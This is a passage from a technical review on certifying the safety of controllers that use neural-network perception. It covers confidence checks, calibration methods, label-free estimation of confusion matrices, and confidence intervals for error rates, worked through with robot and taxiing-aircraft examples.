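Calinescu and colleagues evaluated DeepDECS with the confidence check described earlier, which has a threshold of 0.8, and a robustness check, which requires a certificate for a radius of 0.05. That radius is small compared with the range of the robot's inputs, which are scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The researchers built controllers with neither check, with each one alone and with both, and compared them with controllers for a system with perfect perception.

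Besides the robot, they studied a car that drives itself but may need its driver to take over. A network uses data such as eye movements and heart rate to classify the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive. The data came from people in a driving simulator. The controller then chooses among eight combinations of visual, acoustic and haptic alerts, including none. It must keep the accumulated risk and the nuisance to the driver below set limits over a 45-minute trip, and the aim is to minimize both.

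In both applications, well over half of the test inputs passed at least one check, except that slightly under half passed when the driver system used only the robustness check. The false-alarm rates given earlier imply that the robot's network correctly classified 95% of the clear inputs (class 2) that passed the confidence check, but only 50% of those that failed it.

The counts from the 49,000 test inputs show what this is worth to the controller. If 25% of encounters are collision courses, as in the robot model, the probability that the robot is on one is:

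| Network's output | No check | Check passed | Check failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Clear" | 3.9% | 1.8% | 9.6% |
| "On collision course" | 57% | 82% | 46% |

The check lets the controller distinguish four levels of risk instead of two. As calculated earlier, a robot that proceeds only after a "clear" output that passed the check has a collision probability of 1.16% per waypoint and waits 0.8 times on average. A robot without the check can match that collision probability only by proceeding at random after about one in six "clear" outputs, and it then waits 2.5 times on average.

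Calinescu and colleagues compare sets of such trade-offs. A controller belongs to the Pareto front if no other controller is better on one objective, here safety or journey time, without being worse on the other. For the robot with one check, they varied four waiting probabilities in steps of 0.1, which gives 14,641 combinations, and computed the results of each with PRISM. The driver system had too many combinations to compute them all, so they used a genetic algorithm. They measured how close each front came to the front for perfect perception.

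Either check alone brought the front significantly closer. The robustness check worked slightly better for the robot, and the confidence check worked much better for the driver system. Using both gave the best results in each case, but adding the second check helped far less than adding the first, and it made almost no difference for the driver system.

Calinescu and colleagues describe the robot's certificate as using the network's Lipschitz constant. If a single constant applies to all inputs, both checks of a two-class network are thresholds on the same score gap. Every input that passes the stricter check then also passes the looser one, which may be why the robot's two checks create only three groups instead of four.

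On an ordinary laptop, the checks took from 0.2 ms per input (the confidence check alone) to 110.2 ms (both checks in the driver system). The longer time is acceptable when the system has 30 seconds to notice an unavailable driver, the period that Calinescu and colleagues take from a United Nations regulation. It would be a serious delay for a controller that has to react to every video frame.

For controllers that treat every network output as correct, the expected results differed considerably from the actual ones. The robot's network raises an alarm for 22% of clear inputs, so treating its outputs as correct implies a collision course in 39% of encounters instead of 25%. This probably explains why the expected results were too pessimistic. Only two controllers on the robot's expected front met the 90% safety requirement, and none on the driver system's front met both limits.

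All these fronts come from Markov models that use the measured error probabilities. They show how much the checks help if those probabilities are right, but not whether the chosen controllers would perform as well on new inputs.

### Why an extra check never hurts on paper

An extra check cannot make the best achievable controller worse, because the controller is free to ignore it. Calinescu and colleagues' proof rests on the fact that a new check splits each probability in the table into two parts:

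p(k̂, v | k) = p(k̂, v, new check passed | k) + p(k̂, v, new check failed | k)

For a controller that ignores the new check, the two parts add up to the old probability, and the system behaves exactly as before.

This holds even for a very bad check. If outputs pass the check mostly when the network is wrong, the counts will show this, and the controller can rely more on outputs that fail it. If outputs pass at random, those that pass and those that fail have the same error rates, and the best controller can ignore the check.

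But the proof assumes the probabilities are exact, and with few test inputs a useless check can look useful. Fan and Lin's network missed ten of 210 collision courses. If someone added a check that was no better than a coin toss, the ten misses would split 7 to 3 or more unevenly about one time in three. If only three of the misses pass, a controller that proceeds only when a "clear" output passes the check has a computed collision probability of 0.61% per waypoint. The real figure is 1.02% if the overall miss rate is correct, because the coin toss carries no information.

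Three checks can split the test inputs into as many as eight groups. With ten misses spread across them, some groups would probably contain none. The search for the best controller makes this worse because it favours groups that happen to look safe in the test data. An extra check is therefore worthwhile only if it separates errors clearly and the test data include enough inputs of the rare class to show that it does.

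### Using the network's probabilities directly

Schäfers, Krale and colleagues (2026), in *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations*, use a network's class probabilities without sorting them first. Their controller maintains a belief, which is a probability for every possible state given everything it has observed so far. After an action a and a new image z, it multiplies two factors for each state s′ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

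new belief in s′ ∝ f(s′ | z) × P(s′ | old belief, a)

Here f(s′ | z) is the network's probability for s′ given the image, and the other factor is the probability of s′ predicted from the old belief and the action. Suppose the robot's belief in a collision course is 25% before it looks, and the network gives "on collision course" a probability of 0.8. The new belief is 0.8 × 0.25 / (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75) = 57%. If nothing else changes, a second image with the same output raises the belief to 84%, even if that image is almost a copy of the first.

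The exact update needs the probability of the image given the state, which is the reverse of what the network provides. Schäfers and colleagues convert one into the other with Bayes' rule:

P(z | s′) = P(s′ | z) × P(z) / P(s′)

The term P(z) is the same for all states and cancels out. The derivation assumes that all states are equally common, so P(s′) cancels too. The proof that the resulting update is exact if the network's probabilities are exact relies on this assumption.

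The assumption can change the new belief considerably. In Fan and Lin's test data, only 8.4% of the inputs are collision courses. If a network were perfectly calibrated on that mix, an output of 0.8 would be much stronger evidence of a collision course than the simplified update assumes. Dividing each probability by its class's share of the data raises the new belief from 57% to 94%. Using calibrated probabilities therefore also requires a record of the class mix on which they were calibrated.

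Schäfers and colleagues apply temperature scaling and then try two ways of handling doubtful images. Both use an uncertainty score u, which is higher for more doubtful images:

- The threshold method uses the network's probabilities if u is at most a chosen limit, normally 0.1. Otherwise it replaces them with equal probabilities for all classes, which amounts to ignoring the image.
- The weighting method mixes the two, giving the equal probabilities a weight of u and the network's a weight of 1 − u. It ignores the image if u is 0.5 or more.

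For example, if the network gives "red" a probability of 0.9 among three traffic-light colours and u is 0.1, the weighting method lowers that probability to 0.1 × 1/3 + 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.84.

They tested the methods in simulated tasks. In one, a car must cross a junction on green or yellow when no ambulance is coming. In another, an agent moves around a grid of 25 cells, each of which it can recognise only from photos of a particular type of flower, and has to pick one flower and avoid poisonous ones. The third is a frozen lake with holes in it, in two sizes. The average rewards on clean images were as follows, where higher is better:

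| Method | Junction | Flower grid | Small lake | Large lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore all images | −15.4 | 24.3 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Network's probabilities unchanged | −3.57 | 56.6 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Threshold method | −4.47 | 52.3 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Weighting method | −4.11 | 56.5 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Perfect perception | −3.32 | 57.8 | 0.64 | 0.31 |

Using the unchanged probabilities performed nearly as well as perfect perception everywhere. Allowing for uncertainty brought almost no benefit on clean images, and the threshold method reduced the reward in two tasks because it discarded useful information.

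They then corrupted some of the images by turning random pixels black or white, until either the network's accuracy fell to about 40% or nothing of the original image was left. The belief-based methods performed well in the flower and lake tasks, where they did better than ignoring the images except when almost all of the images were corrupted. The threshold method did better than ignoring the images in every experiment. At the junction, performance fell more steeply because the network often assigned high confidence to wrong outputs on noisy images, and a threshold on an uncertainty score can't detect an error if the score is as low as for a correct output.

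The best threshold also depended on the task. Stricter thresholds helped at the junction when many images were noisy, but using no threshold worked best in the flower grid. Schäfers and colleagues suggest that even an uncertain classification of a flower image may narrow 25 classes to a few, which is more informative than equal probabilities. The weighting method did well in both tasks without tuning.

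They also compared three scores for the threshold method: one minus the confidence, entropy and Monte Carlo dropout. All three did about equally well in the flower grid, but confidence did significantly worse at the junction. Part of this difference may come from using the same limit of 0.1 for all three scores, because that limit is much stricter for entropy. With two classes, one minus the confidence is within the limit when the confidence is at least 0.9, but entropy is at most 0.1 bits only when the confidence is at least about 0.987. The comparison therefore does not show that entropy is better at finding errors.

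Schäfers and colleagues corrupted the images used for planning as well as those used for the final test, so the planner could allow for noise in advance. A robot that meets unexpected fog would not have this advantage. The rewards are averages over 1,000 simulated runs, and the update accounts for errors in the network's probabilities only through the score u. A good average reward therefore does not provide an upper limit on the probability of an accident. To compute one, someone would still have to measure how often the network's outputs are wrong in each true state.

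## What does calibration change in the confusion probabilities?

A confusion probability comes from counting a network's outputs on labelled inputs. Calibration changes the network's confidences, so it can change a confusion probability only if the confidences affect the counting. If the model uses only the predicted class, the confidences have no effect. If a confidence threshold sorts the inputs into groups, as in DeepDECS, recalibration can move inputs from one group to another. If there are no labels and average confidences replace the counts, the safety result depends directly on how well calibrated the network is.

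### How temperature scaling works

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed in 2017, divides all K raw scores by the same positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A temperature T above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, which lowers the confidence, and a temperature below 1 raises it. For the robot's earlier scores of 2.0 and 0.6, a temperature of 1 gives a confidence of 0.80 and a temperature of 2 gives 0.67. Developers fit T on labelled inputs not used in training, usually by choosing the value that makes the true classes most probable. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses the value at which the average confidence equals the accuracy.

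Platt scaling, an older method for two-class networks, multiplies the network's score by one fitted number and adds another (Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera, *Calibration in One Go*, 2026). The added number matters for hazard detectors.

### Using only the predicted class

Dividing all the scores by the same positive number, the temperature, preserves their order, so the top class doesn't change and every test input stays in its cell of the confusion matrix. Fan and Lin's network misses 10 of 210 collision courses at any temperature, and the robot's safety figure stays the same. For this kind of model, a severely overconfident network is as good as a calibrated one that predicts the same classes.

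This is true only if the output is always the most probable class. To reduce misses, a developer might have the robot treat an input as a collision course whenever that class has a probability of at least 0.3. If the temperature then changes from 1 to 2 and the threshold stays the same, every input whose original collision-course probability was at least 0.155 triggers an alarm. Misses become rarer and false alarms more common, so the confusion probabilities have to be estimated again from new error counts.

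Some recalibration methods can also change the predicted class. Vector scaling, for example, can do so because it gives each class its own factor and offset. When Zhang and colleagues applied methods of this kind to CIFAR-100, accuracy fell, and it fell further when the calibration set was small. The predicted class changed mostly on inputs the network was already unsure about. A network recalibrated in this way needs its own confusion matrix, because its predictions can differ from those of the original network.

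### Sorting inputs with a threshold

As noted earlier, a threshold of 0.8 after scaling with T = 2 matches one of 0.94 before scaling. In a two-class network, this follows from the odds. A confidence of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. Scaling with T = 2 takes the square root of the odds, so the odds before scaling were 4² = 16 to 1, a confidence of 16/17 ≈ 0.941. A developer could skip the calibration, set the threshold to 0.941 and get the same two groups.

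With three or more classes, a threshold on the scaled confidence may have no equivalent threshold on the original confidence. Suppose one input has probabilities of 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19, and another has 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. Temperature scaling with T = 2 lowers the first confidence to 0.47 and the second to 0.52. A threshold of 0.5 after scaling then accepts the second input and rejects the first, although the first originally had the higher confidence.

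Calinescu and colleagues count errors after scaling and sorting, so their counts are valid for these groups even if the temperature was poorly chosen.

Now suppose that T was 2 and that a software update removes the temperature scaling but keeps the threshold at 0.8. Inputs with a raw confidence between 0.8 and 0.941 used to fail the check and now pass. Suppose also that this moves a third of the "clear" outputs that used to fail, with misses and correct outputs moving in equal proportion. For the robot that proceeds only after a "clear" that passed, the results are:

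| Confidences | Table | Computed collision probability | Actual collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled | Measured on these groups | 1.16% | 1.16% |
| Unscaled | Left over from before the update | 1.16% | 1.8% |
| Unscaled | Measured again | 1.8% | 1.8% |

If someone measures the table again, the only loss is that the check has become less useful. In an extreme case, a network might be so overconfident that nearly every input passes, and the check would separate almost nothing even though the table was correct. If nobody measures the table again, the model is wrong, and in this example it overstates safety. The same can happen whenever developers refit the temperature on newer data.

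### Putting confidences in place of counts

Labels from operation are often late, expensive or unavailable. In that case one can try to estimate the confusion matrix from the network's own probabilities. Take all n_k′ inputs with output k′. If p_k(x) is the probability that input x belongs to class k, the expected number of class-k inputs among them is the sum of these probabilities:

N(k, k′) = Σ p_k(x) over inputs with output k′ = n_k′ × (average p_k over those inputs)

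Dividing by the estimated total for class k gives the confusion probability:

p(k′ | k) = N(k, k′) / Σ_j N(k, j)

Suppose a network outputs "on collision course" three times, with collision-course probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and "clear" twice, with collision-course probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. The probabilities sum to an estimated 2.4 detected collision courses and 0.4 missed ones, so the estimated miss rate is 0.4/2.8, or 14%. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) sets out these sums for two classes. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, prove that the corresponding averages are unbiased if the network's probabilities are calibrated for the inputs it receives.

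The sums do not need every single probability to be right. They need the average to be right for each class k within each output k′:

average p_k over inputs with output k′ = share of class k among those inputs

A calibration error of zero does not guarantee this. Suppose a detector gives 1,000 "collision" and 1,000 "clear" outputs, all with a confidence of 0.8:

| Output | Confidence | Correct | Estimated collision courses | Actual collision courses |
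|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Collision" (1,000) | 0.8 | 95% | 800 | 950 |
| "Clear" (1,000) | 0.8 | 65% | 200 | 350 |

Of the 2,000 outputs, exactly 80% (1,600) are correct, so the expected calibration error is zero. But the estimated miss rate is 200/1,000 = 0.20, while the true rate is 350/1,300 = 0.27. The estimated false-alarm rate is too high, at 0.20 against a true value of 0.07. In the Markov chain for the robot that proceeds after every "clear", the estimated rates give a collision probability of 5.6% per waypoint and the true rates give 6.6%.

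*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) proves a general version of this for two-class filters that judge whether a chatbot's replies are safe. At any given score, the best single estimate of correctness is the average of the two outputs' accuracies, weighted by how common each output is. Its error for one output is the other output's share multiplied by the gap between the accuracies, here 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15, so the rarer output has the larger error. If 10% of the outputs at this score were alarms, the best single estimate would be 0.68, which is 0.27 too low for alarms and 0.03 too high for "clear".

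No single temperature can correct the example, because both outputs start at 0.8 and any temperature changes them equally. Li and colleagues instead fit a separate temperature for each predicted class. In the example, a temperature of 0.47 for "collision" raises the confidence to 0.95, and one of 2.24 for "clear" lowers it to 0.65. Platt scaling also works, because the number it adds makes "collision" more probable for every input, which raises the confidence of "collision" outputs and lowers that of "clear" outputs. But the added number can also change which class is most probable, so in general the robot must keep acting on the network's original outputs.

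### Which kind of calibration is enough?

Researchers use the word "calibrated" for several different requirements:

| Kind | Requirement | Enough to replace counts? |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence calibration | Of the outputs with confidence c, a share c is correct | No |
| Class-wise calibration | Of the inputs that give class k a probability of c, a share c belongs to class k, for every k | Only with two classes |
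| Full calibration | Among inputs with the same K probabilities, the share of each class matches its probability | Yes |
| Decision calibration | Among inputs that lead to the same decision, the average probability of each class matches its share | Yes |

In *h-calibration* (2025), Huang, Cao and colleagues call full calibration "canonical" and note that the confidence and class-wise versions are weaker. Zhang and colleagues' complete calibration, described earlier, is stricter than full calibration.

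A model that uses only the predicted class needs none of these forms of calibration. A model that also uses a confidence threshold doesn't need them either, provided that the errors are counted after the temperature and threshold are fixed. Estimating the confusion matrix from confidences requires decision calibration, where the decision is the network's output. If a threshold also sorts the inputs, the average predicted probabilities must match the actual class frequencies for each combination of output and threshold result. A controller that uses every image's probabilities to update a belief, as Schäfers and colleagues' controller does, needs full calibration.

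Class-wise calibration is enough for two classes because the probability of a collision course alone determines the output. The example above is not class-wise calibrated, since 95% of the inputs to which the network assigns a collision probability of 0.8 are collision courses.

With three classes, errors can cancel out between outputs. Suppose a network outputs "pedestrian", "car" and "empty road" 1,000 times each, always with probabilities of 0.8 for the output and 0.1 for each of the other two. The actual contents are:

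| Output | Pedestrians | Cars | Empty roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pedestrian" | 800 | 180 | 20 |
| "Car" | 20 | 800 | 180 |
| "Empty road" | 180 | 20 | 800 |

The network gives pedestrians a probability of 0.1 in the last two rows, and exactly 10% of those 2,000 inputs are pedestrians. The probabilities of the other classes also match their frequencies, so the network is calibrated class by class. However, it mistakes 18% of pedestrians for an empty road, while its probabilities imply 10%.

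### What the calibration error does not measure

The expected calibration error covers only the top class, and it also depends on how the outputs are binned. Suppose 100 outputs have a confidence of 0.72 and 82% of them are right, while another 100 have a confidence of 0.78 and 68% are right. In a single bin from 0.7 to 0.8, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.75, so the error is zero. Splitting that bin at 0.75 raises the error to 0.10. Huang and colleagues therefore describe a low binned error as necessary but not sufficient for good calibration.

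The measured value is also an estimate from limited data. If a perfectly calibrated network has 25 outputs in a bin at a confidence of 0.8, the accuracy will differ from 0.8 by about 0.06 on average by chance. These differences add up across bins instead of cancelling because the formula uses their absolute values. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives a confidence interval for a version that squares the differences. If this interval includes zero, the data do not show that the network is miscalibrated.

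A perfect calibration score doesn't make the confidences useful for sorting outputs by their risk of error. The earlier network with the same 7% error probability for every output is one example, and *Beyond ECE* (2026) proves the general case.

Lane (2025) counts 82 major alternatives in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*. Kalampalikis and colleagues follow recent advice and report mainly the Brier score and the log-likelihood, which reward probabilities that are both calibrated and informative. In the example with 2,000 outputs, correcting the confidences to 0.95 and 0.65 improves the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.14, although the calibration error was already zero. But the Brier score alone does not show whether the remaining error affects the misses or the false alarms. For a confusion matrix, the most relevant test is to compare, for each output, the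 average probability of each class with its actual share.

### Newer recalibration methods

Zhang and colleagues' MCCT-I sorts a network's raw scores from lowest to highest, then divides each one by a fitted number for its rank and adds another. Constraints on these numbers keep the scores in order, so the top class never changes. The expected calibration errors below, in percentage points, are averages over ten runs with 15 bins:

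| Network and images | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | Vector scaling | MCCT-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-40, CIFAR-10 | 5.50 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 18.48 | 2.38 | 2.54 | 1.32 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 5.86 | 3.72 | 4.23 | 1.79 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 18.27 | 5.41 | 27.93 | 0.61 |

Temperature scaling removes most of the error on the smaller problems, and MCCT-I's advantage over it is greatest with 1,000 classes. Vector scaling made Inception v3 worse than it was without calibration. A hazard detector with two or three classes would probably gain little from using MCCT-I instead of temperature scaling, at least by this measure.

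Like temperature scaling, MCCT-I cannot account for differences in accuracy between classes with the same sorted scores. It fits its parameters to score ranks rather than classes, so a "collision" output and a "clear" output with the same sorted scores get the same confidence, even if one is right 95% of the time and the other 65%. This makes MCCT-I a good choice for setting thresholds but a doubtful one for estimating miss rates.

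Kalampalikis and colleagues avoid a separate calibration step by training the network and its calibrator together, with the calibrator learning more slowly. In the simplest version, the network's last layer serves as the calibrator, so this version needs no extra parameters and no separate calibration data. In tests on three image datasets, joint training generally matched or outperformed calibration after training. One exception was matrix scaling on CIFAR-10, which worked better when fitted after training. Matrix scaling has K² + K parameters for K classes, or 10,100 for 100 classes, and on CIFAR-100 the version fitted after training failed to converge. Unlike temperature scaling, joint training produces a different network, so any existing confusion matrix no longer applies.

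### What happens when hazards become rarer or more common

As Fan and Lin's table showed, the share of genuine alarms depends on how common hazards are, while the miss and false-alarm rates do not. Take a detector that misses 5% of collision courses and raises a false alarm on 10% of clear inputs. If half of all inputs are collision courses, a "collision" output is right with probability

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 90%.

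If only 5% are collision courses, it is right with probability

0.05 × 0.95 / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 33%.

This change spoils an estimate of the matrix from confidences, which relies on the very probabilities that have changed. Suppose for simplicity that the detector gives every "collision" output one confidence and every "clear" output another, both exactly right for the calibration data:

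| Collision courses in calibration data | Collision courses in operation | Estimated miss rate | True miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 5% | 26% | 5% |
| 5% | 50% | 0.8% | 5% |

The dangerous error is in the last row, where the detector assigns "clear" outputs only a 0.3% probability of being wrong because collision courses were rare in the calibration data. The true probability in operation is 5.3%.

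If the new frequency of collision courses is known, one can easily correct the probabilities by multiplying the odds of a collision course by the new ratio of collision courses to clear inputs and dividing by the old ratio. For an alarm calibrated on equal numbers of each, the odds fall from 9.5 to 9.5 × 0.05/0.95 = 0.5, which corresponds to the 33% calculated above. One can also calculate the new frequency, h, without labels from the share of alarms. If 14.25% of outputs are alarms, then 0.95h + 0.10(1 − h) = 0.1425, so h = 5%. But this calculation assumes that the miss and false-alarm rates are still 5% and 10%, so it cannot be used to check them.

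A related mistake is to average the probabilities over the inputs of each true class instead of over the inputs with each output. Suppose a network gives "collision" a probability of 0.8 for 100 inputs, and 80 of them are collision courses. It is perfectly calibrated and misses none of the 80, yet the average probability of "clear" over those 80 is 0.2, which could be mistaken for a 20% miss rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) warns that such a "soft" confusion matrix may not converge to the true one even with perfect calibration, although the soft matrix was more accurate than counting when there were few labelled samples.

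### How well label-free estimates work

Kivimäki and colleagues tested their method on eight tabular datasets, in batches of 500 inputs. They report the error in recall, which is one minus the miss rate. The average error was at most 1.2 percentage points under the original conditions and at most 6.4 points under changed conditions. They call these mean absolute errors, but the values are much smaller than the spread between batches, so positive and negative errors probably cancelled out. For individual batches, two standard deviations of the error reached 18 points on a dataset where only 3.4% of inputs, or about 17 per batch, belonged to the class of interest.

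The method also produces confidence intervals by treating each input as a coin toss with its own probability. In simulations with perfectly calibrated scores, the 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time or slightly more often. The intervals do not account for calibration errors. The usual measure of calibration error is also a poor guide to errors in estimated recall. Across the datasets, its correlation with those errors was only 0.20, compared with 0.96 for errors in estimated accuracy.

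In *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) compared several methods for estimating performance without labels, using chest X-rays from three collections. They trained networks to detect three conditions and tested each network on its own collection and the other two. Estimates made by averaging the networks' probabilities were much less accurate for recall than for accuracy, and were very poor for precision, the share of alarms that are genuine. They attribute this to poor calibration, but found no conclusive improvement from temperature scaling, even with a separate temperature for each class.

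Their best method does not need calibrated confidences. It uses labelled data to set a confidence threshold so that the share of alarms above the threshold equals the share of alarms that are genuine. If 70% of the labelled alarms are genuine, the threshold is set so that 70% of all the labelled alarms lie above it. If 60% of the alarms in new data lie above the same threshold, the method estimates that 60% are genuine. It does the same for "no disease" outputs with a separate threshold, then derives the rest of the confusion matrix from the two estimates.

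Every method performed poorly when Flühmann and colleagues varied the share of patients with the disease from 5% to 95%. Actual recall stayed constant, as expected, but the estimates derived from the confusion matrix, which are the quantities a Markov model needs, changed with that share.

Li and colleagues tested class-specific calibration on photographs of everyday objects and skin lesions under 197 changed conditions. The photographs of everyday objects came with training data in which some classes were up to 100 times as common as others. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

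| Estimated quantity | One setting for all classes | Separate settings for each class |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.64 | 5.81 |
| Recall | 20.40 | 14.96 |
| Precision | 31.23 | 26.99 |

The improvement is clear, but an average error of 15 percentage points in recall is far too large for a safety model in which the miss rate may be only 5%.

Li and colleagues' method has another drawback for models with more than two classes, because it calibrates the probability of the predicted class and divides the remainder equally among the others. If a three-class network made TaxiNet's heading errors and its confidences were exactly right for each output, this rule would give a 20% probability of mistaking a straight heading for a left one, when the true figure is 30%. This error typically starts the drift off the taxiway. The rule would also give a 45% probability of mistaking a right heading for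 a left one, when the true figure is 11%.

Better calibration in new conditions may help. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for cases where the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and classes does not. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that if that relation changes, a network can remain confident in outputs that are now wrong, and only new labels can reveal the errors.

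Anyone who has the labels used for calibration can count the classifier's errors directly. If calibration fits each output perfectly on that data, the confusion matrix estimated from the confidences is identical to the counted one, so the confidences add nothing. They are useful instead for monitoring a system between rounds of labelling, when a jump in the estimated miss rate is a reason to collect new labels and measure the matrix again.

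## How does limited test data limit the safety result?

The robot's miss rate of 4.76%, from 10 misses in 210 collision courses, is a point estimate, or single best guess, and the true rate could be higher. A network that really misses 6% of collision courses would miss ten or fewer out of 210 about 28% of the time, and one that misses 8% would do so about 5% of the time. Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification with Confidence Intervals to Establish Quality of Service Properties*, warn that model checking compounds such errors because a Markov model's results do not change in proportion to its probabilities. They propose replacing each point estimate with a range and computing a range for the safety result.

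### An interval for one error rate

The Clopper-Pearson interval contains every error rate that fits reasonably well with the test result. For k errors in n inputs and an allowed error probability δ, its two limits are the rates at which

P(k or fewer errors in n inputs) = δ/2 (upper limit)

P(k or more errors in n inputs) = δ/2 (lower limit)

If there were no errors, the lower limit is 0. For the robot's 10 misses in 210 and δ = 5%, the interval runs from 2.3% to 8.6%.

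The 95% confidence level of this interval means that if many teams each tested the network on 210 fresh collision courses, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true miss rate. It is unrelated to the network's confidence in its outputs. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) point out in *What Are the Odds?* that the method achieves at least this level for every true miss rate, which several popular alternatives do not. For example, the textbook Wald interval shrinks to a single point at zero if the test finds no errors.

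Tools that estimate Markov models from samples have mostly used Hoeffding's inequality, which puts a margin of √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) on either side of the observed rate. This is also valid, but the margin is the same whether errors are rare or common. For the robot's miss rate, it gives a range from 0 to 14.1%.

Meggendorfer and colleagues compared their methods with this standard on nine benchmark problems. They used tighter intervals and did not estimate probabilities that could not affect the result, and they matched the standard's precision with 2 to 134 times fewer samples. Much of the gain came from using the structure of the models, since better intervals alone reduced the samples needed by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.4. A similar saving is possible with a confusion matrix. If a controller always reacts to two outputs in the same way, one can add their columns and estimate one probability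 instead of two.

### From intervals to a safety figure

The robot's safety depends on two estimated rates, so both intervals must contain their true values. By the union bound, the probability that at least one interval misses is at most the sum of their individual error probabilities. Allowing each interval a 2.5% chance of error therefore keeps the total at most 5%. The resulting intervals are 2.1% to 9.2% for the miss rate and 11.1% to 14.3% for the false-alarm rate. Each row needs only one interval because its two probabilities sum to 1.

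With miss rate m and false-alarm rate f, the earlier equation for a robot that proceeds on every "clear" becomes

P(collision at this waypoint) = 0.2m / (0.8 + 0.2m − 0.6f).

The result rises with both rates, since each false alarm leads to another look and another chance of a miss. The worst case therefore uses both upper limits. Suppose a journey has five such waypoints:

| Test data | Safe at one waypoint | Safe over five waypoints |
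|---|---|---|
| Point estimates | 98.7% | 93.7% |
| Intervals from the 2,500 inputs | 97.5% to 99.4% | 88.1% to 97.2% |
| Intervals from 25,000 inputs with the same error rates | 98.4% to 99.0% | 92.2% to 95.0% |

The point estimates meet the 90% requirement, but 2,500 test inputs are too few to establish that the robot does. *Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction* (2021) describes this outcome, in which the interval contains the required value and the analysis is inconclusive. The options are to collect more data or accept a lower confidence level. A safety claim needs only the upper limits of the two rates. Assigning the entire allowed error probability to those limits raises the lower bound to 88.8%, still below the required 90%.

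In larger models it is less obvious which values are worst, so a model checker has to find them. For an interval MDP, it repeatedly calculates each state's failure probability from those of its successors. For example, when an aircraft is heading right, the 95% intervals for the probabilities of TaxiNet's three outputs are 9.4–12.1% for "left", 35.6–39.9% for "straight" and 49.3–53.8% for "right". If "left" leads to the highest failure probability and "right" to the lowest, the model checker starts from the three lower limits, which sum to 94.3%, and distributes the remaining 5.7%. It raises "left" to its upper limit of 12.1% and adds the other 3.0% to "straight". The worst case is therefore 12.1% for "left", 38.6% for "straight" and 49.3% for "right".

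The tool chooses probability values separately in each state. TaxiNet's model uses the same heading probabilities at all five positions, but an interval MDP may use different values at each one. The computed range can therefore be wider than the data justify, although it is still valid.

For an error that never occurred in testing, dividing the total error among 1,000 intervals instead of one makes the upper limit only about 3.3 times as high. The number of inputs behind each interval has a much greater effect. In the 225-cell table for pairs of position and heading, for example, TaxiNet's leftmost rows would have only about 133 images each. With a total error of 5% across all the cells, a zero in one of these rows would have an upper limit of about 6%.

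### Errors that never occurred in testing

In 2,101 images, TaxiNet never mistook a left heading for a right one, so the estimated probability of this error is 0. If the true probability is p, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)^2,101. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/2,101) ≈ 0.0014,

or about one error in 700 images. This would add little to TaxiNet's risk, because the opposite mistake, a right heading taken for a left one, has a probability of 10.7%. In a much more accurate network, though, unseen errors could account for most of the risk.

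The same equation shows how many error-free inputs are needed to certify a low miss rate at the 95% level:

| Miss rate to certify | Error-free hazard inputs needed |
|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 299 |
| Below 0.001 | 2,995 |
| Below 0.00001 | About 300,000 |

For small rates, the number of inputs needed is roughly 3 divided by the rate. The inputs must be independent, and each must contain the hazard. Collision courses make up 8.4% of Fan and Lin's test data, so finding the 2,995 needed to show a rate below 0.001 would take about 36,000 labelled inputs from similar data. One miss raises the 2,995 to about 4,740, and ten misses raise it to about 17,000.

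A good network can also fail such a test. If its true miss rate is 0.0005, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of detecting all 2,995 hazards. Developers who plan for the minimum number of inputs therefore need a network whose miss rate is far below the limit they hope to certify. The number of inputs required also depends on the choice of interval. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 1.5 million error-free inputs to certify a rate below 0.001.

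Zero cells also cause a technical problem because their interval starts at 0, here [0, 0.0014], and many algorithms for interval MDPs require a positive lower limit for every possible transition. This requirement fixes which transitions exist before the algorithm runs. Suppose a robot is stuck waiting and can leave only if the classifier makes an error that it never made in testing. The robot waits forever if the probability of that error is exactly 0, but eventually leaves with probability 1 if it is positive, however small.

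Deleting the transition meets the algorithm's requirements but assumes that the error is impossible. Setting the lower limit to a tiny positive number, such as one in a billion, barely changes the result over a limited number of steps. Over an unlimited run, however, it rules out the possibility that the robot waits forever, so one should also check the model without the transition. Meggendorfer and colleagues describe another solution for systems in which every possible transition has at least a known minimum probability. Enough samples can then rule out unseen transitions. Such a minimum seems hard to know for a neural network's errors.

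### Intervals for TaxiNet

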